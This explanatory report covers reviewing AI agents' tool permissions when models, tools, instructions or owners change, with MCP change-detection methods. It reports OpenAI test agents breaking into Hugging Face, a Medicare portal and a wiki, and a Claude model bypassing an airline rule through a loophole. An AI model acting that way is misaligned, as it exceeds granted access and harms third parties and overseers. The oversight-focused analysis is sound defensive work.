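| 27 June | An alert reported a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
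| 5 July | After an internal software store failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reported unusual activity involving identities and permissions |
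| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the link publicly |

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had a detailed record of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had records of its own agents, but nothing in the alert of 19 July pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. No trace identifier connected the two sets of records, so investigators had to rely on these coincidental matches.

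Many of the tests inside OpenAI used a shared credential for the software store, so a log entry under that credential couldn't by itself show which agent had made the request. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research workloads after the July outage.

The alert of 27 June is harder to judge. A scan is probably not rare in a network used for hacking tests, and this one looks more significant in hindsight. But the responders established that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't appreciate the significance of this in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better records alone wouldn't have solved this, because the finding also had to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests.

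More details of the attack also emerged over time. OpenAI called its findings preliminary in its first public statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

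### The Australian government portal

Another case from the same summary took much longer to come to light. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and messages released in Australia's parliament.

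The access happened at about four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Other accounts give the earlier date for this reason, so a log's timestamps need a time zone. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
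| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of the incident | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first reading of it | Almost 36 hours |

OpenAI found the access weeks later by reviewing records it had kept. A company spokesperson, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the review began after the Hugging Face incident. According to Information Age's timeline, it covered billions of agent evaluation and training runs. An earlier review could have shortened the first delay. *Auditable Agents* calls the time from a violation to its discovery the audit detection latency. An organisation can reduce it by deciding in advance how soon someone will check each type of record.

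OpenAI attributed the next delay, which was unrelated to logging, to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since wrongly accusing an agent can also cause harm, but OpenAI could have told the agency it was still investigating. The email then went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it stayed until the next afternoon.

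OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. This is reassuring only if OpenAI's records would have captured such access, which an investigator could test by comparing them with the portal's logs.

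Such reviews can also raise suspicions about harmless activity. Australia's prime minister named three other government websites the agents might have visited, but the deputy prime minister later said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

### Why the builder shouldn't be the only reader

The engineer who built the refund agent is often the best person to explain its log. She knows, for example, that an empty result field means a timeout, while an outsider might mistake it for a failed payment. But she also chose what to log and what counted as normal. If she wrongly assumed that refunds always go through the gateway, she probably won't look for ones that bypassed it. She may also be reluctant to report a mistake of her own.

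Outsiders can notice problems that a builder misses or doesn't report. Customers, not OpenAI's monitoring, exposed the gap in its audit log. In September, outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had taken over a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They could do this because they could read the wiki's records without OpenAI's help.

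OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't specify in its statement what it had known or when, and it blamed the lack of an industry disclosure standard. A standard would help companies decide what to report, but outsiders would still need access to records to check whether a company had followed it.

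The head of customer service isn't an independent reader either, because she approved the agent's permissions. A small shop can't employ a separate audit team, but it can give its outside accountant read-only access to the agent's log and the payment service's log. The accountant should choose for herself which refunds to examine before she asks the engineer to explain the entries.

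## What makes an approved tool grant out of date

An accountant who checks the agent's refunds compares them with its grant, which the payment service stores roughly like this:

```
refund-agent   issue_refund   up to order price   approval above £200
```

The entry records the permission but not the reasons for it. The head of customer service approved the permission after watching the agent handle test conversations, and much of what she relied on can change while the entry stays the same.

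| What the approval relied on | At launch | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools | lookup_order and send_email | The shop adds a tool that reads customer files |
| The tool itself | Sends money back to the card | The payment provider rewrites its description or code |
| Model | The one in the tests | The shop moves to a cheaper model |
| Instructions | "Refund only goods that arrived broken" | Someone shortens them |
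| Account | Can only issue refunds | Its role gains store credit |
| Users and data | Households buying kitchen goods | Trade customers, or orders for medicines |
| Owner | The head of customer service | She leaves |

A tool grant is out of date when something its approval relied on has changed, so the reasons for approving it may no longer hold. The grant may still be safe, and its owner might quickly approve it again, but until then nobody has approved the arrangement that now exists.

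The payment service enforces the £200 refund threshold whatever model the shop uses, so a new model can't weaken that part of the approval. But the head of customer service also relied on the model to judge whether a kettle really arrived broken, and a new model might be worse at it. The more an approval depends on limits that other systems enforce, the fewer changes can undermine it.

### The agent gains a tool

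Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted the 177,436 public agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite. The number had grown 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,888 in January 2025. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period.

Stein also distinguished tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they make up only 36% of published tools. Developers seem to favour tools that act over tools that only read.

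The download figures are a rough guide to use. They cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, including tools that no agent calls. They also don't show how often organisations add tools to already-approved agents. But many tools are available, and Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) says, "Every tool you add is a permission change", even though connecting one can look like a minor technical job. Oso sells software for managing permissions, but the shop's own tools show why the claim is reasonable.

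### How a new tool changes the old grants

An agent with lookup_order and send_email can already reveal one customer's order to another. Suppose the shop adds read_customer_file so that the agent can take earlier complaints into account. The files contain phone numbers and notes about customers' health. The agent can now email one customer's health notes to another, even though read_customer_file seems acceptable on its own because it sends nothing out of the shop. The agent can therefore do more harm with send_email than before, under the same grant.

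A new tool can also cancel a limit on an old one. Suppose the shop adds change_contact, which corrects the email address on an order. It neither reads private files nor sends anything. But send_email may write only to the address on the order, and the agent can now choose that address:

```
change_contact   order 61774   email = stranger@example.com
send_email       order 61774   to    = stranger@example.com   complies
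```

The shop's nightly check would pass this email, because the two addresses match.

An owner who reviews only the new tool will miss problems that arise when the agent combines it with tools it already has. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Most pairs are harmless, but some dangerous sequences involve more than two steps. In an example from Oso, an agent reads sensitive data, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company, though each step may look reasonable on its own.

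In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked how, when an agent gains new tools and resources, an organisation should determine the sensitivity of the data it combines and whether a user may see the combined answer. For example, a delivery schedule and a note that a customer is on holiday may each be fairly harmless, but together they reveal when her house will be empty with a parcel on the doorstep. A member of staff might be allowed to see each of them without anyone having considered the combination. Booth and colleagues don't propose an answer, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

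New tools can also make an agent worse at its existing work. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model make realistic changes to 123 MCP servers and then tested agents on 201 tasks. Adding a tool lowered the agents' scores by an average of 0.96 points out of ten, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. The head of customer service might therefore need to recheck how well the agent handles refunds, even if the new tool is unrelated to refunds.

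### A tool changes behind the same name

In September 2025, an update made the postmark-mcp package malicious. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to a server belonging to the package's developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September.

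If the shop's send_email tool had used this package, the model would have requested the right recipient, the harness would have recorded that recipient, and the tool would have reported success. Every email would have broken the rule about recipients by also going to an extra one, but a check of the harness's log would have found no violations. The extra recipient would have appeared only in the mail system's own log, which is where Koi advises users to look.

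It is unclear how many organisations the package affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, guessing that a fifth were in active use, estimated that 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total. Neither figure shows how many organisations sent email through the malicious version. The developer later deleted the package from the public registry, but this didn't remove copies already installed.

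Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the package was impersonating the company, which had nothing to do with it. A careful reviewer might therefore have rejected the package at launch. But if Koi is right about the earlier versions, a reviewer who checked only the code of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, and that approval would have been out of date after the next update.

Software can also keep applying an approval after the approved configuration has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Once a user had approved an MCP configuration, an attacker who could edit the shared file could replace its harmless command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Check Point Research reported the flaw in July 2025 and found that the next version asked for approval after any edit, even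 an added space.

Changes made without malicious intent can matter just as much. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code. When an agent requests a new repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. An organisation that approved version 1.4 and then went back to 1.3 because of an unrelated fault could accidentally publish its code.

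An approval can even go out of date while a call is waiting to run. Kim and Kang built a test tool that sent its result to a default recipient if the model didn't name one. They changed the default after the model had made its request but before the system had permission to run it. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient. Similarly, if the shop's payment provider updated issue_refund between a colleague's approval at 15:18 and the refund at 15:20, her approval could apply to a tool that no longer worked as she expected.

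### How often tools change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of each server in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry's entries for 89 days. Liu and colleagues compared the tools themselves in the first and latest versions of 515 servers.

| Study | Result | Main limitation |
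|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 51.1% of servers with several versions changed their description, packages or web address; 4.2% moved to a different host | The registry doesn't store tool definitions |
| Bharti | 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days; about three-quarters never changed in 89 days | Covers registry entries, not the live tools |
| Liu and colleagues | Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired 22.1% | No fixed period, and only servers that the researchers could run |

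The first two results are closer than they look, because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version, which can't show a change. As a share of the whole registry, the figure is about 21%, close to the quarter of entries that changed in Bharti's study. The match is only approximate because the two studies covered different periods and compared different details.

Some servers also change far more often than others. In Bharti's data, the most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes. An organization whose tools come from servers that rarely change might go months without a change, while one that depends on a frequently changing server could see several in a week. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the servers with several versions had at least one silent change, where a description or destination changed but the identifiers didn't. These servers had nearly three times the odds of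 a serious security finding. The changes didn't necessarily cause the weaknesses, and Kraishan considers most of the moves to new hosts routine. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Only Liu and colleagues measured changes to tool definitions, which matter most for a grant. More than half of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version, so an owner shouldn't expect a tool to stay as she approved it.

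Even a helpful edit can change an agent's behaviour. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and found them all. After the tool's description was edited to suggest looking up station codes, the agent searched only one pair of stations, and its score fell from ten to five. Over five rounds of simulated changes, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, though newer models may adapt better.

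### A new model or new instructions

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which different models ran the same business for a year, each told to maximise its final bank balance. ChatGPT 5.2 made $3,591, Gemini 3 made $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Claude agreed and then backed out. A simulation can't show how these models would treat real customers, but this one shows that models given the same instruction can behave very differently. If the shop replaced its model with one that behaved this way, the log might show an email promising a refund but no call to issue_refund, and the agent would have stayed within all its grants.

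Upgrades within one model family can also cause failures. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Claude failed tasks that others had handled. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 added an extra layer around its output. Some functions, including user login, remained stable. A model upgrade is therefore a reason to check the agent again, though the upgrade alone doesn't show that the agent has become worse.

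Instructions can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* mentions a test in which models play an airline's service agent and the airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy flights. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of how the model got round this. The rules allowed cabin changes, and they allowed flight changes on tickets in higher cabins, so the model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. When Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent flight changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole.

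So a few words changed the agent's behaviour while its tools and permissions stayed the same. An edit could also have the opposite effect. For example, an engineer who shortened the refund agent's instructions to save money might remove a sentence that had closed a loophole. Some agents also load reusable packs of instructions called skills, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes that these may behave differently with different versions of a model.

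According to *AI Assurance* (2026), changing the model and the instructions together is riskiest. If the shop changed both and wrong refunds increased the next day, it wouldn't know which change to reverse.

### Wider permissions, new users and new data

An account can gain access to more services without anyone editing it. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) documents an example. For years, Google had told developers that they could put the keys for services such as Google Maps in the public code of a web page. If a colleague later switched on Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same cloud project, any unrestricted key in that project could also be used to access Gemini, including files the organisation had uploaded there. The keys' owners received no warning. Leon found 2,863 such keys on public websites. One belonged to Google and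 had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed.

Google first said this behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026.

A service account can gain access in much the same way as these keys did. Suppose refund-agent has a role called support-tools, which it shares with the shop's staff. An administrator gives the role permission to issue store credit because the staff need it. The agent's account can now issue store credit too, although the list of accounts and roles hasn't changed.

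A grant can also go out of date because the data it covers changes, even if its wording doesn't. The grant for lookup_order lets the agent read any order in the shop's database. This is fairly low-risk while the orders are for kettles and mugs. But if the shop buys an online pharmacy and imports its orders, the agent can also see which medicines people take.

Kim and Kang produced a smaller version of this problem with OpenClaw, a program for running agents. A model asked for a list of tasks in an empty session. In all three runs, after the connection dropped and resumed, the identical request reached another session and returned the task stored there. The tool's description had not changed.

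New users can make an approval out of date too. The shop limits each customer to refunds on her own orders, which works when a customer is one person. If the shop opens the chat to trade customers, 50 employees of a hotel might share one account. Any of them could read what the others had ordered, or get a refund without the hotel manager's knowledge.

### The owner leaves

If the head of customer service leaves, the agent works as before, but the shop loses the person who knew why £200 seemed a sensible threshold and who might have noticed that change_contact had undermined the limit on emails. Other changes are then more likely to go unnoticed. Her successor becomes responsible for the grants without having judged whether they make sense.

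Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human principal and fall within what that person delegated. Only the owner's standing grant covers a small refund, so after she leaves, the refund's record leads to someone who no longer has authority in the shop. None of the studies of changing tools measured how often this happens, so the argument that a change of owner makes a grant out of date depends on this reasoning, not on data.

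### A silent model update

The company that provides a model may change it without telling anyone. *AI Assurance* notes that providers don't always publish a list of changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that ordinary change control misses such updates because they happen at the provider, so the organisation using the model has no change of its own to record. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in an organisation's compliance documents may not be the one it is using.

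This is difficult to prove from outside. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured link between the model's evaluations and other agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the software around the model. *Test Before You Deploy* has weaker evidence, a piece of code from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. Models vary from run to run, so a single failure could easily be chance.

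Suppose the shop's provider does change the model. The grant is then out of date, because the head of customer service approved an agent that behaved in a certain way, and it may now behave differently. But the model's name in the log hasn't changed, so nobody at the shop knows, and weeks can pass before anyone has a reason to review the grant.

### A new backend behind the same interface

A tool's code can change while its name, description and arguments stay the same. Kim and Kang tested two real examples. An older version of a tool for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, wrongly treated one argument as a command option and created a file, while a newer version rejected the same request. An older version of DBHub, a database tool, changed data even in read-only mode, while a newer version blocked the change. The relevant part of each tool's description was the same in both versions,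 so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change in behavior.

Here the updates made the tools safer. Someone who approved DBHub in read-only mode presumably believed that it couldn't change data, but this became true only with the update, at least for this request. Going back to the old version would have been dangerous, because the tool would again have been able to do something that person thought they had ruled out.

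Suppose the shop's payment provider starts to send refunds as store credit instead of returning money to the card. The call still contains an order number and an amount, and the result is still "refunded". But the grant is out of date, because the head of customer service approved a tool that returns customers' money. An approval covers what a tool does, even if the shop can see only its interface.

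### A new use for an old tool

Suppose a customer complains that the kettle she bought last week is now £8 cheaper. The agent can't change prices, but it can issue refunds, so it refunds her £8. The refund is well within the grant, and the model, instructions and tools are the same as at launch.

Strictly speaking, nothing has made this grant out of date. The agent could always have used refunds as discounts, but the head of customer service hadn't thought of it. The airline agent's loophole was similar. According to the account that thezvi quotes, it appeared without explicit instruction and persisted across several versions of the model during testing, so a single update probably didn't introduce it.

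But her approval also relied on a belief about how the agent would use the tool. The £8 refund shows that this belief was wrong, so she has the same reason to reconsider as if the tool had changed. She might discover a new use from the records of the agent's calls, but not by comparing old and new versions of the software. She may decide to approve price-match refunds, with a lower limit of their own.

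## How a change-triggered review works

Many of the changes that put a grant out of date happen at a definite moment, such as when an engineer deploys a new model or an administrator edits a role. A change-triggered review is a check of a tool grant that starts because something the approval relied on has changed. A periodic review starts on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed. The procedure has six steps:

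1. Write down what the owner approved, in enough detail for a program to compare it with the running system.
2. Compare the two, whenever a signal arrives and at regular intervals.
3. Classify each difference by the harm it could do.
4. Decide whether the agent keeps the tool during the review.
5. Renew the grant, narrow it, withdraw it or reverse the change.
6. Store the decision beside the call log.

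An engineer can automate most of the comparison. The decision belongs to the owner, because she knows why she approved the grant.

### Writing down what the owner approved

For the refund tool, the record of the approval might look like this, with invented hashes:

```json
{"grant": "issue_refund", "version": 3,
 "owner": "head of customer service", "approved": "2026-03-01",
 "scope": {"maximum": "order price", "approval_above": 200},
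 "agent": {"model": "model-a-02", "version": "14"},
 "tools": {"lookup_order": "2c9a", "issue_refund": "5d1e", "send_email": "b078"},
 "tool_server": "payments.example",
 "account_permissions": "77f3",
 "relied_on": "200 test conversations; one person per customer account",
 "expires": "2026-09-01"}
```

The record lists all three tools because each tool's risk depends on the other two. No program can check the "relied_on" field, but a reviewer needs it to judge whether a change matters.

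Pinning means storing the hash of an approved tool definition and asking for fresh approval if the definition no longer matches. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends it for all MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to tool servers. The paper compares pinning with package managers, which trust a package's name only together with a hash of its contents, and with phones that ask again when an app update needs new permissions. It also recommends identifying a tool by its server as well as its name, so that a stranger's server can't offer its own issue_refund and receive the shop's calls. According to *ETDI* (2025), clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's full definition again after a user approves it.

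The hash detects changes only in the fields it covers. *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide from the MCP server framework FastMCP, leaves the choice of fields to each application. Socket shows code from Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that hashes a tool's description, input schema and title. That hash would stay the same if only the format of the tool's results changed. In a small test for the personal learning project *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 found that hashing only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight changes. It is safer to hash the whole definition and accept a few unnecessary alerts.

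As with hashed call records, every program that hashes the text must prepare it the same way. When Bharti checked 18,543 stored security verdicts against current registry descriptions, 781 seemed to be about text that had since changed. In 34 of these, the only difference was that one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other hadn't. The shop should also keep the full text of each definition, because a hash shows that something changed but not what.

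### Comparing and classifying

Suppose the nightly comparison finds this:

```
model                 model-a-02   model-a-02   same
account permissions   77f3         77f3         same
issue_refund          5d1e         90b7         changed
```

The engineer compares the two texts and finds that the payment provider has added a sentence to the description. She then places the change in a risk tier:

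| Tier | Examples | Grant during the review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A tool that reads private data or moves money; a tool that moves to another host; wider account permissions | Suspended, or the change held back | The owner, before the agent uses what changed |
| Medium | A new model, edited instructions, a rewritten tool description | Narrowed, or the old version stays | The owner, after tests |
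| Low | A software patch from a known supplier that leaves the definitions unchanged | Kept | Automated tests, with a monthly list for the owner |

An edit's size is a poor guide to its tier, since one added line of code made the postmark-mcp package copy every email to a stranger. Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again whenever a server moves to a different host. A mistake about such a move could send every later call to the wrong company.

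### Keeping or suspending the grant

When the shop makes a change itself, it is usually safest to keep the old version running until the review is over. When a provider changes a tool on its own servers, the old version may no longer exist. The head of customer service then has to suspend the grant, narrow it or temporarily accept the risk.

Her choice depends partly on whether staff could handle the agent's work during a suspension. The shop's agent issues about eight refunds a day, which staff could handle themselves for a day or two. A company with 2,000 refunds a day probably couldn't do that, so it might let the agent continue issuing small refunds and send the rest to staff. The head of customer service could respond to the new sentence in the description of issue_refund by lowering the approval threshold from £200 to £50 until she has read the test results.

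### Recording the decision

The review leaves its own entries beside the call log:

```
14 May 02:10   last comparison with 5d1e
14 May 09:12   rev-12   issue_refund 5d1e -> 90b7; approval now above £50
14 May 16:40   rev-12   renewed as grant version 4 by head of customer service
               reason:  provider explained partial refunds; 50 tests unchanged
```

If each tool call's record includes the version of the grant in force, an auditor can find every refund made under a particular approval. Here, she can also see that the definition changed sometime between 02:10 and 09:12, and that refunds in those seven hours went out under the old £200 threshold. The review should cover those refunds as well as the future of the grant.

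A reason is worth recording even when the owner renews a grant unchanged. Without one, her successor can't tell whether she considered the change that triggered the review or just clicked "renew".

### Signals that something has changed

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pipeline | Models, instructions and tools that the shop changes | Changes at a provider |
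| MCP's change notice | Changes to the tools a server lists | Servers that send no notice; new code behind the same definition |
| Scheduled comparison of hashes | Changed definitions, with or without a notice | New code behind the same definition |
| Alerts on permission edits | Wider roles and new permissions | Data that becomes more sensitive under the same permission |
| Events in the identity system | An owner who leaves or moves | An owner who stays but stops paying attention |

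A deployment pipeline is the software that tests a new version of a program and puts it into use. It is the most useful signal for the shop's own changes because it can also stop them. If an engineer deploys a model that doesn't match the approved record, the pipeline can block the deployment until the owner has decided. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a way to control outside tools similarly, by copying their definitions into the shop's own code. The text the model receives then changes only when an engineer approves an edit, although the provider can still change the tool itself.

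MCP has a notice for changes to a server's list of tools, but since the July 2026 version a client has to ask for it. As Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains, the client opens a long-lived stream with a request like this, shortened here:

```json
{"method": "subscriptions/listen",
 "params": {"notifications": {"toolsListChanged": true}}}
```

The server first confirms which types of notice it will send, leaving out any it doesn't support. It must not send types that the client hasn't requested. A harness that never opens the stream, or ignores a missing type in the confirmation, might wrongly take the lack of notices to mean that nothing has changed. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers, the client fetches the list again when a notice arrives. The harness can then compare the new hashes with the approved ones.

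Notices can also get lost. The stream ends if the connection drops, and the July version of the protocol removed the web transport's ability to redeliver missed messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The harness should therefore fetch the whole list after every reconnection. Each list now includes a period during which clients may reuse it, so a harness that relies on its stored copy can be out of date for that long.

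The notice can make a review start sooner, but the shop shouldn't depend on it, because some servers may not send it and some clients may not act on it. An earlier version of the specification, quoted in GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, only recommended that servers send it. Someone running a malicious server has good reason not to send it. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users complained that the editor didn't act on the notice during a session.

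The identity system can trigger a review when a grant's owner changes. For example, when the head of customer service leaves, the shop disables her login, and that can start a search for every grant in her name. This works only if the grants name a person as well as a job title.

### Precedents in change management

Organisations already review access when circumstances change. Under PS-5, the SP 800-53 control for staff transfers, an organisation must check whether an employee who moves to another post still needs her current access, and change it where the new job requires. An employee who moves from payroll to marketing should lose access to the payroll system when she transfers, not at the next quarterly review. The same reasoning applies to an agent that moves from household orders to medicines. Giving the agent a new model is more like replacing the employee, because the new model inherits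 the old one's access.

SP 800-53, as reproduced in NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)*, also requires organisations to analyse a system change for its possible effects on security and privacy before making it. This applies even to systems in the lowest of NIST's three security categories. According to Open Security Architecture, the analysis includes a risk assessment to determine whether the change calls for additional controls. For systems in the highest category, the organisation must also try the change in a separate test environment.

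*CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, a related control that applies to the upper two categories, governs how organisations approve changes. It describes boards that review proposed changes, covers unscheduled and unauthorised changes, and calls for auditing before and after a change. In a small organisation, the board could be the head of customer service and one engineer.

These controls suit changes the shop plans, because it can do the analysis while the old version is still running. They are harder to apply when a provider changes a tool without warning, because the shop can't start its analysis until it notices the change.

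AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, applies both kinds of review to agents:

| Part of the guidance | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Immediate alerts | Notifies the security team in near real time when someone changes an agent's permissions |
| Automated analysis | Scans agents' roles for excessive or unused access, and works through the findings weekly |
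| Formal reviews | Sets dates by risk, so an agent that can change production data gets more frequent reviews than one that only provides information |
| Records | Keeps dated findings, the action taken and a sign-off for each review |

AWS considers both automated analysis and human review necessary. A program can check every role every day, but a person has to judge whether an unused permission is needed for work planned next month, or whether anyone expected yesterday's edit. AWS warns that automation alone "produces findings no one acts on", and that people without automation review too rarely to catch changes in time.

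The guidance recommends AWS's own products, but the method doesn't depend on them. A more important limit is that the alerts cover only permissions. If a payment provider rewrote issue_refund or the shop changed the agent's model, the permissions would stay the same and no alert would go out. Microsoft goes further and recommends mandatory re-approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially, but it doesn't define "materially", so the shop would have to define it in its risk tiers.

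### How much sooner the review happens

Suppose the shop reviews its grants every 90 days and a change happens at a random time. The change waits 45 days on average, and up to 90. Now suppose that triggers catch 80% of changes, that each triggered review takes a day, and that the quarterly reviews continue:

```
average delay = share caught x review time + share missed x half the interval
              = 0.8 x 1 + 0.2 x 45
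              = 9.8 days
```

At eight refunds a day, the agent would issue about 78 refunds instead of 360 under an out-of-date approval after an average change. If the shop dropped the quarterly review, nobody would ever review the missed 20%.

Nine of the 9.8 days come from the changes that the triggers miss, so faster reviews would help very little:

| Change to the arrangement | Average delay |
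|---|---|
| Triggered reviews take an hour instead of a day | 9.0 days |
| Triggers catch 90% of changes | 5.4 days |
| Periodic reviews happen every 30 days | 3.8 days |

Triggers don't always save work. With periodic reviews alone, the shop could get the same 9.8-day average by reviewing its grants every 19.6 days, or about 19 times a year. With triggers, ten changes a year would lead to eight triggered reviews, for a total of 12 including the four scheduled ones. Fifty changes would raise the total to 44. Each triggered review is smaller because it starts from a known change, but an organisation whose tools change constantly may do better to group minor changes into one weekly review.

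The 80% is an assumption. Studies of how often tools change don't show what share of those changes an organisation's alerts would catch. The calculation treats all changes as equally harmful, but somebody who alters a tool maliciously will try to avoid the triggers. It also assumes that a quarterly review finds everything the triggers missed, but a reviewer who only rereads an unchanged definition won't find new code behind it.

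Changes can also be more frequent soon after a server is listed. In Bharti's data, one group of newly listed servers had 20.2 changes to their registry entries per 1,000 server-days in their first week and 6.9 by their tenth week. A change made the day after a quarterly review would go unreviewed for 89 days. The shop should therefore check a newly published server more often in its first weeks, regardless of its normal review schedule.

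### Too many reviews

An owner who gets too many reviews may approve them by reflex, as staff may with refunds. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo compare this reflex to a login attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated confirmation requests until the account holder approves one. A review procedure could cause the same reflex without an attacker, and the log would then contain signed renewals for changes that nobody had considered.

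The choice of triggers greatly affects how often reviews happen. If ten servers changed at the average rate in Bharti's data, their registry descriptions would change about seven times a year in total, while some part of their registry entries, including version numbers, would change about 54 times. These figures don't cover the tool definitions themselves, but they suggest that a full review for every new version number would waste most of the owner's attention.

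Risk tiers are the main way to reduce the owner's review work, because for low-risk changes the owner sees only the failed tests and the monthly list. The shop can also remove grants that the agent no longer needs, which leaves fewer to review.

It is unclear how many grant reviews a person can do carefully each week. Experience with login requests shows that the problem is real but doesn't give a safe number. The shop can test itself by occasionally submitting a change it knows to be dangerous in a test system and checking whether the owner rejects it.

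### Changes that give no signal

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed, even though the researchers had fixed the version of every server. Three were weather tools with new data. Another three changed after a reinstallation, because their developer kit accepted a range of versions of a dependency. The seventh tool recommends AWS documentation, and its answers eventually differed completely from the originals. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but comparing version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

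One proposal is to store a tool's responses to test requests when the tool is approved, then repeat the requests later and check whether the responses have changed. In an experiment with 16 tasks, some tools were replaced with versions that had the same description but returned different values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests didn't cover the part that had changed. By the benchmark's measure, the agent completed every task with or without the check, so an organisation that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

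The shop could look up an invented order every night and check that the price and address come back as expected. Testing issue_refund this way would move money unless the payment provider offered a test system. Legitimate updates also set off the check, as the weather tools would have, and the shop must store new responses after each one.

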